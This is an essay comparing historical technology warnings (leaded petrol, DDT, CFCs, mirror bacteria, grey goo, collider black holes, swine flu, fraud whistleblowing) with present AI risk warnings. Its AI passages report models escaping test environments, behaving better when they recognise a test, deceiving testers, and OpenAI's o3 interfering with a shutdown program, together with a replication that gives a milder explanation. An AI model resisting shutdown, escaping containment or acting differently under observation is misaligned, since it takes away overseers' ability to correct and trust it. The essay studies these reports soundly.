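The year 2000 began with few serious failures, and people still argue about why. The economist John Quiggin has argued that much of the money spent on repairs was wasted, since countries that started late and spent little, such as Italy and South Korea, came through about as well as the United States. Defenders of the repairs reply that those countries used software and equipment that others had already fixed, and that fewer of their essential services depended on old programs.

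The Y2K bug was real. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave 154 of them the wrong risk of having a child with Down's syndrome. It is harder to say how much disaster the repairs prevented. The fairest test would compare organisations in the same country that used similar software and differed in whether they repaired it, but few people collected such data. Unlike the DNA rules, the repairs could not be undone in stages to see what happened. An AI company that prevented a catastrophe by slowing down would face the same problem, because critics could cite the absence of a catastrophe as proof that the delay had been pointless.

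### Mirror life

The molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms. Natural proteins use left-handed building blocks and natural DNA uses right-handed ones. Chemists can make mirror-image versions of both, and some biologists hoped to build a whole bacterium from them.

Thirty-eight scientists warned in *Science* in December 2024 against creating mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in natural bacteria. They argued that a mirror bacterium might escape many of the immune defences of people, animals and plants, which recognise natural molecules by their shape, and that the viruses that keep ordinary bacteria in check could not infect it. In the worst case, it would spread widely and cause lethal infections in many species. The group thought such an organism was probably at least a decade away.

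Some of the signatories had themselves worked towards creating mirror bacteria. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota had received American government money to develop a mirror cell, and chose not to seek more when the grant ran out. Like Berg, she gave up a line of research but continued her career. The signatories asked other scientists not to create mirror bacteria, and funders not to pay for the work, unless new evidence showed that it was safe. They wanted research on individual mirror molecules to continue, since these may make useful drugs.

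Other institutions have mostly responded with discussion and advice. Some of the scientists helped to set up a non-profit, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, and researchers met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss which research should be off limits. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror life, but none of this legally prevents a laboratory from trying. Researchers also disagree about intermediate steps, such as building a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. A mirror ribosome could help to manufacture drugs, but it would also bring researchers closer to making a mirror bacterium.

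No one knows whether the danger is real, and the only conclusive test would be to build the technology. If people heed the warning and don't build it, they may never find out whether the warning was necessary.

### Why some warnings led to action

| Case | Could those who warned stop the work? | What they asked for | Competitors | Cost of stopping or fixing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | No | A demonstration, or published surrender terms | None close to a bomb, but fear of a Soviet one | Possibly a longer war | Ignored |
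| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Yes, in their own laboratories | A pause in certain experiments | Few laboratories | Months of delay | Heeded |
| Star Wars, 1985 | No, they could only refuse to take part | An end to reliance on software nobody could test | The Soviet Union | A president's main defence project | Heard, with little direct effect |
| Challenger, 1986 | Only through their managers | No launch below 53°F | None for that launch | A short delay | Overruled |
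| Year-2000 fault | Only through their employers | Corrected dates by a fixed deadline | Many, all with the same deadline | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Heeded |
| Mirror life, 2024 | Yes, in their own laboratories | No mirror bacteria | Few laboratories | Low, since most related work continues | Heeded so far |

Control over the work is the condition that best matches which warnings succeeded. Berg and Adamala could begin by stopping their own experiments, but Szilard and Boisjoly had to persuade other people. The Challenger engineers had a precise remedy, no rival was about to launch first, and a delay would have done little harm. But they failed because the decision belonged to managers who wanted to satisfy an important customer.

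Warnings are sometimes acted on even when the remedy is expensive. The year-2000 repairs were by far the most expensive remedy on the list to be carried out in full, but a bank that ignored the fault would have damaged its own records. Owners seem willing to pay a great deal when they would bear the loss themselves. Before the 1986 Challenger launch, by contrast, NASA's managers were under pressure to launch on schedule, while the crew bore most of the risk.

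A specific request helps because listeners know what they would be agreeing to. But Szilard's request was specific too, so whoever makes the request also needs access to the person who decides. Rivals make restraint harder because each can argue that stopping alone would achieve nothing. No rival made that argument in 1974, when the new technique was only about a year old and most of the researchers relied on public grants. Genentech, the first company built on the technique, was founded in 1976, so a call for the same pause in 1980 would have had to persuade investors as well as scientists.

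The pattern is only suggestive, because these are six well-known cases and most differ from one another in several ways. They also don't show how often such warnings prove right, since that would require counting the forgotten ones too.

### How AI companies compare

In 2026, control over AI development is divided. A researcher who resigns, as Coxon did, leaves a vacancy the company can fill, so in this respect he resembles Boisjoly more than Berg. Chief executives can stop their own companies' training, and several called for a slowdown in September. They are closer to Berg's position than any engineer is, but they answer to investors, and the slowdown Anthropic proposed depends on other companies agreeing.

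AI insiders' proposals have become more specific. The employees' letter in July asked for tools that might one day slow development, a request that is hard to refuse but also hard to carry out. Amodei's suggested wait of 60 to 90 days is closer to Thiokol's 53°F minimum launch temperature. It still needs an agreed way to decide when a new model is strong enough to require the wait, because a model's strength can't be measured as directly as temperature.

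The biggest differences between AI and genetic engineering in 1974 are competition and the cost of pausing. Several American companies and their Chinese rivals are racing to build the same thing, and the models that worry their staff are also their main products. Berg's colleagues could pause two kinds of experiment and carry on with the rest of biology. Newport argues that companies could give up the most dangerous kind of AI agent at little cost, though the companies evidently disagree. If Newport is right, AI would be more like mirror life, where researchers can keep the useful molecules without making the organism.

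AI should be easier to restrain than biology in one respect. A small laboratory can work with DNA, but training the most advanced AI models takes huge data centres and specialised chips that mostly come from one company. Governments could therefore find and monitor the people they need to regulate, if they chose to.

AI risks are harder to test. NIH scientists could measure the danger of recombinant DNA in mice, inside a secure building, but two AI companies reported in 2026 that their models had broken out of test environments. A model that recognises a test may also behave better during it than afterwards, which O-rings and viruses cannot do. Companies may therefore have to make decisions with evidence no better than Boisjoly had about the O-rings.

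No American law requires a company to show that an advanced model is safe before training it, so the burden of proof falls on worried employees who want to stop. They cannot prove that the next model will escape human control, and each model that doesn't cause a disaster makes their case look weaker, just as each successful shuttle flight made the engineers' case look weaker. The mandatory risk assessments in Amodei's plan would put more of the burden on the companies.

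## Past alarms raised by outsiders

Outsiders cannot halt a technology by stopping their own work, as the biologists did in 1974. They have to persuade other people, often while experts with far more experience of the technology insist it is safe. Outsiders eventually won that argument over leaded petrol, pesticides and ozone-destroying chemicals, but lost it over self-copying machines the size of molecules and black holes in particle colliders.

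### Leaded petrol

In 1921 General Motors found that tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking. Soon after production began, 13 to 15 of the workers who made it died and more than 300 became psychotic, according to Needleman's *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (1998). The manufacturers suspended sales in May 1925, and the US Surgeon General called a conference on whether leaded petrol endangered the public.

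*Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) describes how professors from Yale, Harvard and Columbia warned the conference about lead in exhaust fumes. They had excellent credentials but little evidence, because most of the data came from the industry or from studies it sponsored. Robert Kehoe, a young doctor whom General Motors had hired to study its factories, promised that the companies would stop selling leaded petrol if anyone showed "an actual hazard". He argued that until then, nobody should throw away such a useful product because of opinions.

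In 1926 a government committee found no good grounds for banning leaded gasoline, but it warned that longer use might cause chronic disease and wanted the research to continue. The Public Health Service left the industry to pay for that research, and most of the money went to Robert Kehoe. He ran a laboratory the industry had built for him and was medical director of the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the lead additive.

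Kehoe argued for decades that lead was a natural part of the human body. He had found it in factory workers who did not handle the additive. When critics objected that the factory had contaminated them too, he tested villagers outside Mexico City and found lead there as well. But the villagers cooked and ate from pottery that contained lead. Kehoe also believed that the body normally got rid of as much lead as it took in, and that poisoning began only above a threshold. His argument would have been flawed even with better measurements, since a substance found in everybody can still be harmful.

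Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, was using lead to work out the age of the Earth when he kept finding far more of it than theory predicted, even in his laboratory chemicals. He built a laboratory with filtered air and purified chemicals, then looked for lead in places that industry had barely touched, such as old layers of Greenland ice, fish from deep in the Pacific and ancient mummies buried in sand. Kehoe could not have seen the difference between such places and polluted ones, because his own equipment added lead to every sample.

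Patterson also traced where the lead came from. Lead has several isotopes, atoms that differ slightly in weight, and the mixture varies with the source. Caltech's *Lead*, an October 1965 summary of his findings, reports that air in Los Angeles, petrol in San Diego and snow on a remote mountain all contained the same mixture. Lead that settled on the ocean floor in prehistoric times had a different mixture. The table compares how much lead Americans absorbed with Patterson's estimates for an unpolluted world.

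| Source | Unpolluted world (micrograms a day) | American city, 1965 (micrograms a day) |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1 | 20 |
| Water | 0.05 | 1 |
| Air | 0.004 | 10 |
| Tobacco, for a heavy smoker | None | 10 |

A non-smoker in a city therefore absorbed about 30 times the natural amount of lead. Patterson had to infer the natural figures from the chemistry of similar metals, and concluded that the average American's body held about 100 times as much lead as it naturally would. That was probably an underestimate. He put the average level in blood at 0.25 parts per million, or roughly 25 micrograms per decilitre, which is more than 1,500 times the pre-industrial estimate in *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century*.

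When Patterson submitted his findings to a medical journal in 1965, Kehoe was one of the reviewers. Kehoe recommended publication so that readers could see the faults of a man "woefully ignorant" of the field. The charge that Patterson was working outside his field was partly fair, since he had no medical training and predicted harm he had not measured. But he was a geochemist, so he was qualified to study how much lead the environment contained and where it came from.

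At a Senate hearing in 1966, Senator Edmund Muskie asked Kehoe whether he was certain that lead was harmless at levels too low to cause obvious poisoning. Kehoe replied, "I have more experience in this field than anyone else alive." That was probably true, but he would have had the same experience and the same employer whether or not lead was safe, so his confidence should hardly have changed the senators' estimate of the danger.

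Patterson later wrote that representatives of Ethyl had offered him research money in return for favourable results. After he turned them down, the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute did not renew their contracts with him. When the National Academy of Sciences reviewed airborne lead in the early 1970s, it left Patterson off the panel, made Kehoe a consultant and let industry scientists draft some sections.

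The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered the first cuts in petrol lead on health grounds in December 1973. Bridbord and Hanson (2009), in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, recall drafting that rule and explain why they did not base it on Patterson's work, which had shown that the lead in the environment was not natural. The EPA thought he was probably right, but his findings did not show how much harm a given amount of lead in petrol would do, and it feared that the industry would discredit them in court. It relied instead on newer studies of lead in roadside dust and in children's blood. Removing lead also depended on a change in car design, as new cars needed lead-free petrol because lead ruined the catalytic converters that cleaned their exhaust.

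Needleman reports that American children's average blood lead fell from 15 micrograms per decilitre in 1978 to 3.6 two decades later. *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* cites an estimate by McFarland and colleagues that leaded petrol lowered the IQ of living Americans by about 824 million points in total. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021, according to UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over, eliminating a major threat* (2021).

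Forty-eight years passed between the Surgeon General's conference and the EPA's rule. Kehoe was only one cause of the delay, since before 1970 no federal agency had clear authority to protect the public from such hazards. But he gave officials a reason not to investigate, and because the industry controlled research money, for decades hardly anyone could show he was wrong.

### Rachel Carson and the president's committee

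Rachel Carson was a trained biologist and a bestselling author, but no university or laboratory backed her when she published *Silent Spring* in 1962. She argued that DDT and similar pesticides were building up in wildlife and people and could cause cancer. According to *Reading Rachel Carson* in The New Atlantis, *Silent Spring* contained no original research and drew on more than ten years of other scientists' investigations.

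Many critics attacked Carson's standing. William Darby, who chaired the biochemistry department at Vanderbilt University, reviewed the book for *Chemical & Engineering News*. His review, *Silence, Miss Carson* (1962), listed eminent scientists and committees who disagreed with her, compared her qualifications with theirs and concluded that "this book should be ignored". Environment & Society Portal's *The Personal Attacks on Rachel Carson as a Woman Scientist* quotes a former secretary of agriculture who privately called her "probably a communist". Environment & Society Portal's *Industrial and Agricultural Interests Fight Back* reports that two chemists at the pesticide maker American Cyanamid led the industry's campaign against her.

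Darby also made some serious points. He noted that spraying had helped Mexico reduce the number of people living in malarial areas from 18 million to 1.5 million in about five years. He also wrote that Carson had given no example of a person harmed by pesticide residues on food.

President Kennedy asked his science advisers to investigate, and their panel of nine, mostly university scientists, reported in May 1963. The President's Science Advisory Committee's *Use of Pesticides* (1963) supports Darby on several matters. The panel thought that farmers and health officials had to keep using pesticides, and that residues on food rarely exceeded federal limits. But the report also described DDT in fish far out at sea, and an average of 12 parts per million in the fat of Americans who did not work with it.

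The panel also undermined one of Darby's main reassurances, that the legal limits for residues rested on extensive tests and left a wide margin of safety. It found that regulators had set limits for dieldrin, aldrin and other compounds without finding a dose that had no effect on animals. It recommended that the country aim to eliminate persistent toxic pesticides, and acknowledged that few people had known pesticides were toxic until Carson's book came out.

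Carson and the press treated the report as a vindication, and the report quietened many of her critics, according to Environment & Society Portal's *The US Federal Government Responds*. The EPA stopped licensing DDT in 1972 and later banned or severely restricted all six compounds she had singled out. The panel had not confirmed her most serious claims about human health, because it considered the long-term effects unknown. But it had checked the evidence, so readers no longer had to decide whether to trust a writer who had no laboratory.

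### From a prediction to the ozone hole

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were popular in refrigerators and spray cans because they are not very poisonous and react with almost nothing. In 1973 the independent scientist James Lovelock and colleagues reported that, for the two main CFCs, nearly all the gas ever made was still in the air. According to *(R)Evolution of Refrigerants*, they saw "no conceivable hazard" in this.

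In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. Chlorine destroys ozone, and the ozone layer shields life from ultraviolet light. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, then loses it to a free oxygen atom and can react with more ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules this way.

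This was a forecast, but other chemists could test parts of it by measuring the reactions in a laboratory and using balloons to look for the products in the stratosphere. In 1976 the National Academy of Sciences found strong support for the theory, according to the website History of Information. Two years later the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans.

The industry resisted. *The man who helped alert the world to a looming disaster*, by the environmental campaign group EIA, quotes a 1975 advertisement in which the chemical company DuPont objected to a valuable industry being "hypothesized out of existence" and asked for more facts. Kehoe had made much the same demand in 1925, when DuPont was a maker of tetraethyl lead.

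By 1982 the National Academy expected that CFCs would eventually destroy only 5 to 7 per cent of the world's ozone, and public interest faded. In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. Even sceptical scientists in the chemical industry began to concede the point, according to the preface to Rowland and Molina's *The CFC-Ozone Puzzle* (2001).

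Molina and Rowland had correctly identified the cause of ozone loss but had not predicted the ozone hole. They expected a gradual loss in the upper stratosphere, and their theory had left out the reactions on polar cloud particles that caused the hole. More research before acting would not necessarily have shown that the danger was smaller than they feared.

In September 1987 governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. They signed about two weeks before scientists announced the aircraft measurements that most clearly tied the ozone hole to chlorine. In 1988 DuPont, which was by then developing substitutes to sell, said it would stop making CFCs. Governments later tightened the treaty into a near-total ban.

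In *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol*, Chipperfield, Dhomse and colleagues (2015) used a model of the atmosphere to show that the treaty had prevented much greater ozone losses by 2013. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026) reported that the 2025 ozone hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. Weather affects the hole from year to year, so the long decline in atmospheric chlorine is better evidence of recovery than any single season.

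### Grey goo

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Eric Drexler, an engineer who had studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described "assemblers", hypothetical molecule-sized robots that could build almost anything by putting atoms in place. He hoped they would end scarcity and cure diseases, but he also warned that assemblers able to copy themselves might escape and turn the living world into more assemblers, a disaster that became known as "grey goo".

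Both the promise and the danger of the robots came from their ability to copy themselves. Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, calculated that one robot placing a billion atoms a second would take about 19 million years to make a few grams of material. If the robots could copy themselves, 60 doublings would produce more than a billion billion of them, which could together do the same job in under a thousandth of a second.

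Smalley argued in Scientific American in 2001 that such robots were impossible. To control a chemical reaction, he said, a robot would need "fingers" to handle all the atoms around the reaction site, and there is no room for that many. The fingers would also stick to the atoms they moved. Drexler answered that he had never proposed fingers, and that living cells already build molecules with tiny machines. Smalley replied that the machinery of cells works in water and can't make things like steel or silicon chips. In the last round of the exchange, which Chemical & Engineering News published in December 2003, he told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children."

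Sarah Kaplan and Joanna Radin studied this exchange in *Bounding an Emerging Technology* (2011). They use the sociological term "boundary work" for efforts to decide whose research counts as part of a field and who may speak for it. Smalley was doing boundary work when he cast Drexler as a storyteller instead of a chemist, and so was Drexler, who wanted "nanotechnology" to mean his own programme.

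Kaplan and Radin argue that the magazine also helped draw the boundary. They call it "para-scientific" because it is closely tied to scientific journals but aims at a wider audience, including people who influence policy. Its editors turned complicated uncertainties into a contest between two men with opposite views. Readers could then pick a winner without working through the chemistry, and only Smalley had a Nobel Prize. The same magazine had published Darby's attack on Carson 41 years earlier.

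Chemists had a financial reason to keep Drexler out. The American government had started a large nanotechnology programme in 2000, the same year that the computer scientist Bill Joy warned in Wired that self-copying machines might destroy humanity. Researchers who mostly made new materials did not want the public to associate their work with grey goo. Congress considered paying for a study of Drexler's kind of manufacturing, but the law that President Bush signed in December 2003 provided instead for a study of molecular self-assembly, a more conventional branch of chemistry.

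The field excluded Drexler without refuting him. In 2006 a committee of the National Research Council decided that nobody could yet reliably predict what his machines might achieve, and recommended experiments. By then Drexler had scaled back his warning, though he still believed in the technology. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued that factories could build things atom by atom using machines fixed in place, which could not survive outside. A runaway machine was therefore unlikely to arise by accident, though someone might still build one on purpose. Neither Drexler nor the chemist who disputed his claims had an experiment that could settle whether assemblers were possible, so the chemist's greater prestige gave him a large advantage.

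### Black holes in particle colliders

Walter Wagner, a former radiation safety officer, asked in a 1999 letter to Scientific American whether a new American particle collider might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. The collider's laboratory commissioned a review by physicists, who found no danger. Wagner later sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which the European laboratory CERN was about to start near Geneva.

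CERN's physicists published a longer safety review in 2008. They explained that under the standard theory of gravity, the LHC was far too weak to create a black hole. It could create one only if space had extra dimensions, and even then the black hole should evaporate almost instantly. But nobody had ever seen a black hole evaporate, so the physicists also looked for an argument that did not depend on evaporation.

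Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, constantly hit the Earth with as much energy as the LHC's collisions or more. The reviewers calculated that these rays had already produced as many collisions on Earth as about 100,000 LHC programmes would. Critics pointed out that anything a cosmic ray creates would be moving fast and might pass through the planet, whereas a collider's black hole could be slow enough to stay. The physicists therefore turned to white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are so dense that they would trap even fast black holes. Many such stars have survived for more than a billion years.

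The philosopher Toby Ord and two colleagues raised a subtler objection in 2010. An argument that the chance of a disaster is one in a trillion may itself contain a mistake. If the chance of a mistake were one in 1,000, and the chance of disaster given a mistake were one in 10,000, the total risk would be about one in 10 million, which is 100,000 times the calculated figure. CERN's best answer was that it had several separate arguments, and all of them would have to be wrong for a disaster to happen.

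American judges dismissed Wagner's case, and the LHC has been colliding particles since 2009 without harming anyone. Physicists have searched its detector data for tiny black holes and found none.

CERN's physicists wanted their machine to run, so they had a motive to reassure people, as Kehoe did. But Kehoe's evidence came from his own laboratory, while CERN's physicists cited white dwarfs, which anyone with a telescope can study. Insiders' reassurance deserves much more trust when it rests on facts that they did not produce and cannot control.

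### Why measurements mattered

The outsiders who prevailed had either measurements that others could repeat or the backing of an official body. Patterson had measurements of ice and isotopes, and Molina and Rowland described chemical reactions that any well-equipped laboratory could test. Carson relied on other people's measurements, but the president's advisers later endorsed much of her case. Drexler and Wagner had only arguments about what future machines might do.

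Another possible explanation is that the successful outsiders had measurements because they were right, since only real dangers leave traces. The 1925 conference suggests that this explanation is incomplete. The professors there were right about lead and came from leading universities, but they lost because they had no data. A true warning can apparently fail for decades if nobody has measured the harm.

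Measurements alone were not enough to bring about regulation. The EPA avoided relying on Patterson's lead measurements, and regulators found it easier to act once carmakers needed lead-free petrol and chemical companies had substitutes for CFCs.

### Philosophers' warnings about AI

When Bostrom and Yudkowsky began warning about AI, they were in much the same position as Drexler, because engineers could reply that real machines would not behave as the two men imagined. But hardly anyone was trying to build Drexler's assemblers, while several of the world's richest companies are trying to build superintelligence. An argument about a future machine deserves more attention when people are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to build it.

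Defenders of the philosophers can also reply that researchers have since measured how AI models behave. In 2025 Palisade Research, an outside non-profit, gave OpenAI's o3 model a series of maths problems and warned it that the computer would shut down before it had finished. In 79 of 100 runs, the model interfered with the shutdown program so that it could continue. It still interfered in 7 of 100 runs when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. The experiment tested the philosophers' prediction about switching AI off, and it used a model that was available to other researchers.

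Two researchers at Google DeepMind, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, repeated the test and offered a less alarming explanation. They thought the model was confused about which instruction mattered more. When they stated clearly that the shutdown took priority over the maths, the model complied every time. Researchers can therefore now test outsiders' claims about AI, which they could never do with Drexler's claims.

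The present evidence about AI most resembles the evidence about ozone between 1974 and 1985. Researchers have observed parts of the predicted process, including deception in tests and escapes from test environments, but not the disaster itself. Molina and Rowland's critics could wait for a hole to appear over Antarctica because there was still time afterwards to repair most of the damage. If the philosophers are right, an equally convincing measurement of a permanent loss of control over AI would come too late to be useful.

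## Counts of past alarms and how they ended

Outsiders' warnings can look wise or foolish depending on whether the example is leaded petrol or black holes in colliders. To learn how often outsiders or insiders are right, researchers need a list of warnings chosen without regard to how they turned out. Several have tried to compile one, but most of their lists leave out at least one kind of case.

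### Why famous cases mislead

A warning can end in four ways, and people remember some of them much better than others.

| | The danger was real | The danger was not real |
|---|---|---|
| People acted | Little harm follows, so the warning may look like a false alarm | Nothing happens, and the precaution may get the credit |
| People did not act | Disaster, followed by inquiries and books | Nothing happens, and almost everyone forgets the warning |

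Most famous warnings are ones that people ignored before a disaster. Suppose insiders give 100 warnings and are right about 30, while outsiders give 1,000 and are right about 50. If decision makers ignore half of each group's warnings, whether right or wrong, they will ignore 15 correct warnings from insiders and 25 from outsiders. A historian who studied these correct but ignored warnings would find more from outsiders, even though an insider's warning was six times as likely to be right.

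Secrecy could distort the record in the other direction. An employee who warns only a manager may never appear in any history, even if the manager ignores the warning and a disaster follows.

### Collections of ignored warnings

The European Environment Agency published 14 histories of health and environmental hazards in 2001. According to the agency's *Twelve late lessons*, the editors asked each author when the first credible scientific warning appeared and what regulators did about it. In every case, regulators had failed to act on early warnings. The editors also asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary, but received no suitable ones. The agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) added cases such as leaded petrol, DDT and mobile phones, but most cases in the two volumes are still ignored warnings. The volumes therefore show how long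 a true warning can go unheeded, but they can't be used to estimate what share of warnings are true.

In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976), the British sociologist Barry Turner studied the public inquiries into three British disasters and found that organisations had dismissed complaints from outsiders. At Aberfan in Wales, a heap of coal waste slid onto a school in 1966 and killed 144 people, years after local officials had written to the National Coal Board about the danger. At Hixon in 1968, a train hit a slow-moving lorry on an automatic level crossing. The lorry's owners had earlier complained about a narrow escape at a similar crossing, and the railway had replied dismissively. Turner thought that such organisations assumed they understood the hazards better than any outsider could.

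Turner's finding fits the way the lead industry treated Clair Patterson, but three disasters can't show whether organisations are usually wrong to dismiss outsiders. The Coal Board and the railway must have received many complaints about dangers that never caused harm, and no inquiry examined those. Turner also didn't compare outsiders with employees, whom managers can dismiss just as easily, as they did before the Challenger launch.

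Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism adviser, and R. P. Eddy tried to work out how to recognise a correct warning in advance. Their book *Warnings* (2017) calls experts who were right but ignored "Cassandras", after the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed. MIT News reported that Clarke told an MIT audience that such people "see the thing buried in the data". One such Cassandra was Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst who spent years telling regulators that Bernard Madoff's investment fund was a fraud.

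Clarke and Eddy's "Cassandra Coefficient" has four parts, according to the review site Mal Warwick on Books: the danger, the expert, the critics and the decision makers. Clarke told Big Think in an interview that each part has several criteria. A promising candidate for a Cassandra is a proven technical expert who reasons from data and feels personally responsible for raising the alarm. The danger has often never happened before, which makes it easy to dismiss.

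Clarke and Eddy then looked for living Cassandras and chose Yudkowsky as their candidate on AI. He fits some of the criteria much better than others. Superintelligence would be unprecedented, and few people feel more responsible for warning about it, but by 2017 he had not built a notable AI system.

A bigger problem is that Clarke and Eddy drew their criteria mainly from people who had turned out to be right. Walter Wagner, who feared that a collider would destroy the Earth, also warned of something unprecedented and was dismissed. Studying vindicated experts can't show whether such traits are rarer among people who are wrong. The blogger Bayesian Investor (2018) notes that officials believed at least one expert in the book, who got a nuclear site properly protected. This expert seemed more confident, or perhaps louder, than the others, and the blogger was disappointed that Clarke and Eddy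 found no other difference.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

For *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature for phrases such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases in which someone had claimed that regulators overreacted. Most came from a few books and articles, several of them by critics of regulation.

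They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed, with at least "high confidence", that the activity did not pose that risk. They checked the conclusions of international scientific panels first, then those of national bodies, and turned to individual studies only if neither existed. The table gives their verdicts.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
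|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Nobody regulated the activity | 11 | Measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| The precaution could create another risk | 6 | A possible ban on nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

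The other three false alarms were a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, American reluctance to approve irradiated food, and extra planting of maize in 1971 to make up for a crop disease that did much less damage than expected. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is no reason to avoid precautions.

The swine flu scare shows that people with excellent access can raise a false alarm together. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at an American army base fell ill with a flu virus resembling the one that killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919. The government's flu specialists had never seen a new strain appear without causing a major epidemic. One member of their advisory committee suggested making a vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, but the committee never properly discussed this. President Ford then met the country's leading experts, who voted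 unanimously to vaccinate everyone.

About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials suspended the programme that December. Roughly one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people had developed a rare nerve disease, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. The feared epidemic did not occur anywhere that winter, even in countries that had not vaccinated. Without those countries for comparison, officials could have credited the vaccine. The experts' unanimous agreement was weak evidence because they relied on the same theories about when epidemics recur.

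Critics can dispute several of the other verdicts. An earlier version of the review appeared as *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, argued that this version used questionable criteria to label highly uncertain risks as real. The flavouring monosodium glutamate, for example, is among the real risks, although the US Food and Drug Administration considers it generally safe.

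The definition also excludes some of the best-known false alarms. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and colleagues suggested in The Lancet, a leading medical journal, that the MMR vaccine might be linked to autism. Large studies found no link, but many British parents had already refused the vaccine. Hansen and Tickner do not count this as a false alarm, because no regulator restricted the vaccine. That makes sense in a study of regulation, but a count of how often warnings are wrong should include Wakefield's.

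The four false alarms are about 5 per cent of the 88 cases. Adding all 11 unregulated cases would raise the figure to 17 per cent, but that would overcount, since they include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that seriously injured many women. If the 32 uncertain dangers also proved imaginary, the figure would be 53 per cent. The review includes only warnings that somebody had called overreactions, so none of these figures is the error rate of warnings in general. The review is good evidence that such accusations are often wrong or premature, but much weaker evidence of how far to trust the next alarm.

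### Which sources were right more often

The sociologist Allan Mazur studied 31 public controversies about health risks between 1948 and 1971, according to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, Resources' review of his book. He took the cases from an earlier researcher's list and judged them decades later, when the science was much clearer. He found that 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not.

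Warnings that began with ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen campaigners. Unusual efforts to attract publicity did not affect whether a warning was valid. If the same holds for AI, the 169 million views of Coxon's post are no reason to believe or doubt him. A published experiment in which a model deceives its testers deserves more trust than a resignation post, wherever the post's author works.

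Rachel Carson doesn't fit Mazur's rule well, because she wrote as a citizen rather than as a researcher at an institution. Wakefield doesn't fit well for the opposite reason, since he worked at a London medical school and published in The Lancet. Thirty-one cases are also too few for precise odds, and all had attracted enough attention to become controversies. Still, of all these counts, Mazur's comes closest to measuring how accurate different kinds of speaker are. It favours researchers over campaigners but doesn't separate company scientists from academics.

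### Who exposed corporate frauds

Fraud is a good subject for comparing insiders with outsiders, because the facts are hidden inside a company and investigators can eventually check them. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed the fraud. The companies' own managers or directors revealed 64 of the frauds, and the table covers the other 152. Its last column gives more weight to frauds that led to larger fines and settlements.

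| Who exposed the fraud | Cases | Share of cases | Share weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17 per cent | 17 per cent |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 22 | 14 per cent | 14 per cent |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 14 per cent | 16 per cent |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 13 per cent | 9 per cent |
| Journalists and other publications | 20 | 13 per cent | 24 per cent |
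| Auditors | 16 | 11 per cent | 7 per cent |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 10 | 7 per cent | 6 per cent |
| Others | 17 | 11 per cent | 8 per cent |

Employees exposed one in six of these frauds, more than any other group. Their true share may be higher, because some could have secretly tipped off a reporter. The best-known whistleblower is not always the person who exposed the fraud first. The press called Sherron Watkins, an executive at the energy company Enron, the whistleblower, but Dyck and colleagues credit the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal with exposing the fraud there.

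Inside information made a group about 15 percentage points more likely to expose a fraud. That advantage was no longer statistically detectable when larger frauds were given more weight, perhaps because a big enough story justifies digging through public records. Insiders may keep their advantage with AI, since journalists can't test an unreleased model however hard they try.

Of the employees who exposed fraud and gave their names, 82 per cent said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. Half of the 16 auditors who exposed fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with only about 15 per cent of auditors when someone else outside the company exposed it. The outside evaluators whom some AI companies now allow in may face similar pressure, because they depend on the companies for access.

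Rewards also brought employees forward. American law gives people who expose fraud against the government 15 to 30 per cent of the money recovered. In health care, where the government pays many of the bills, employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. A person who stands to gain millions is not testifying against their own interest, but their motive matters less when a court can check the accounts.

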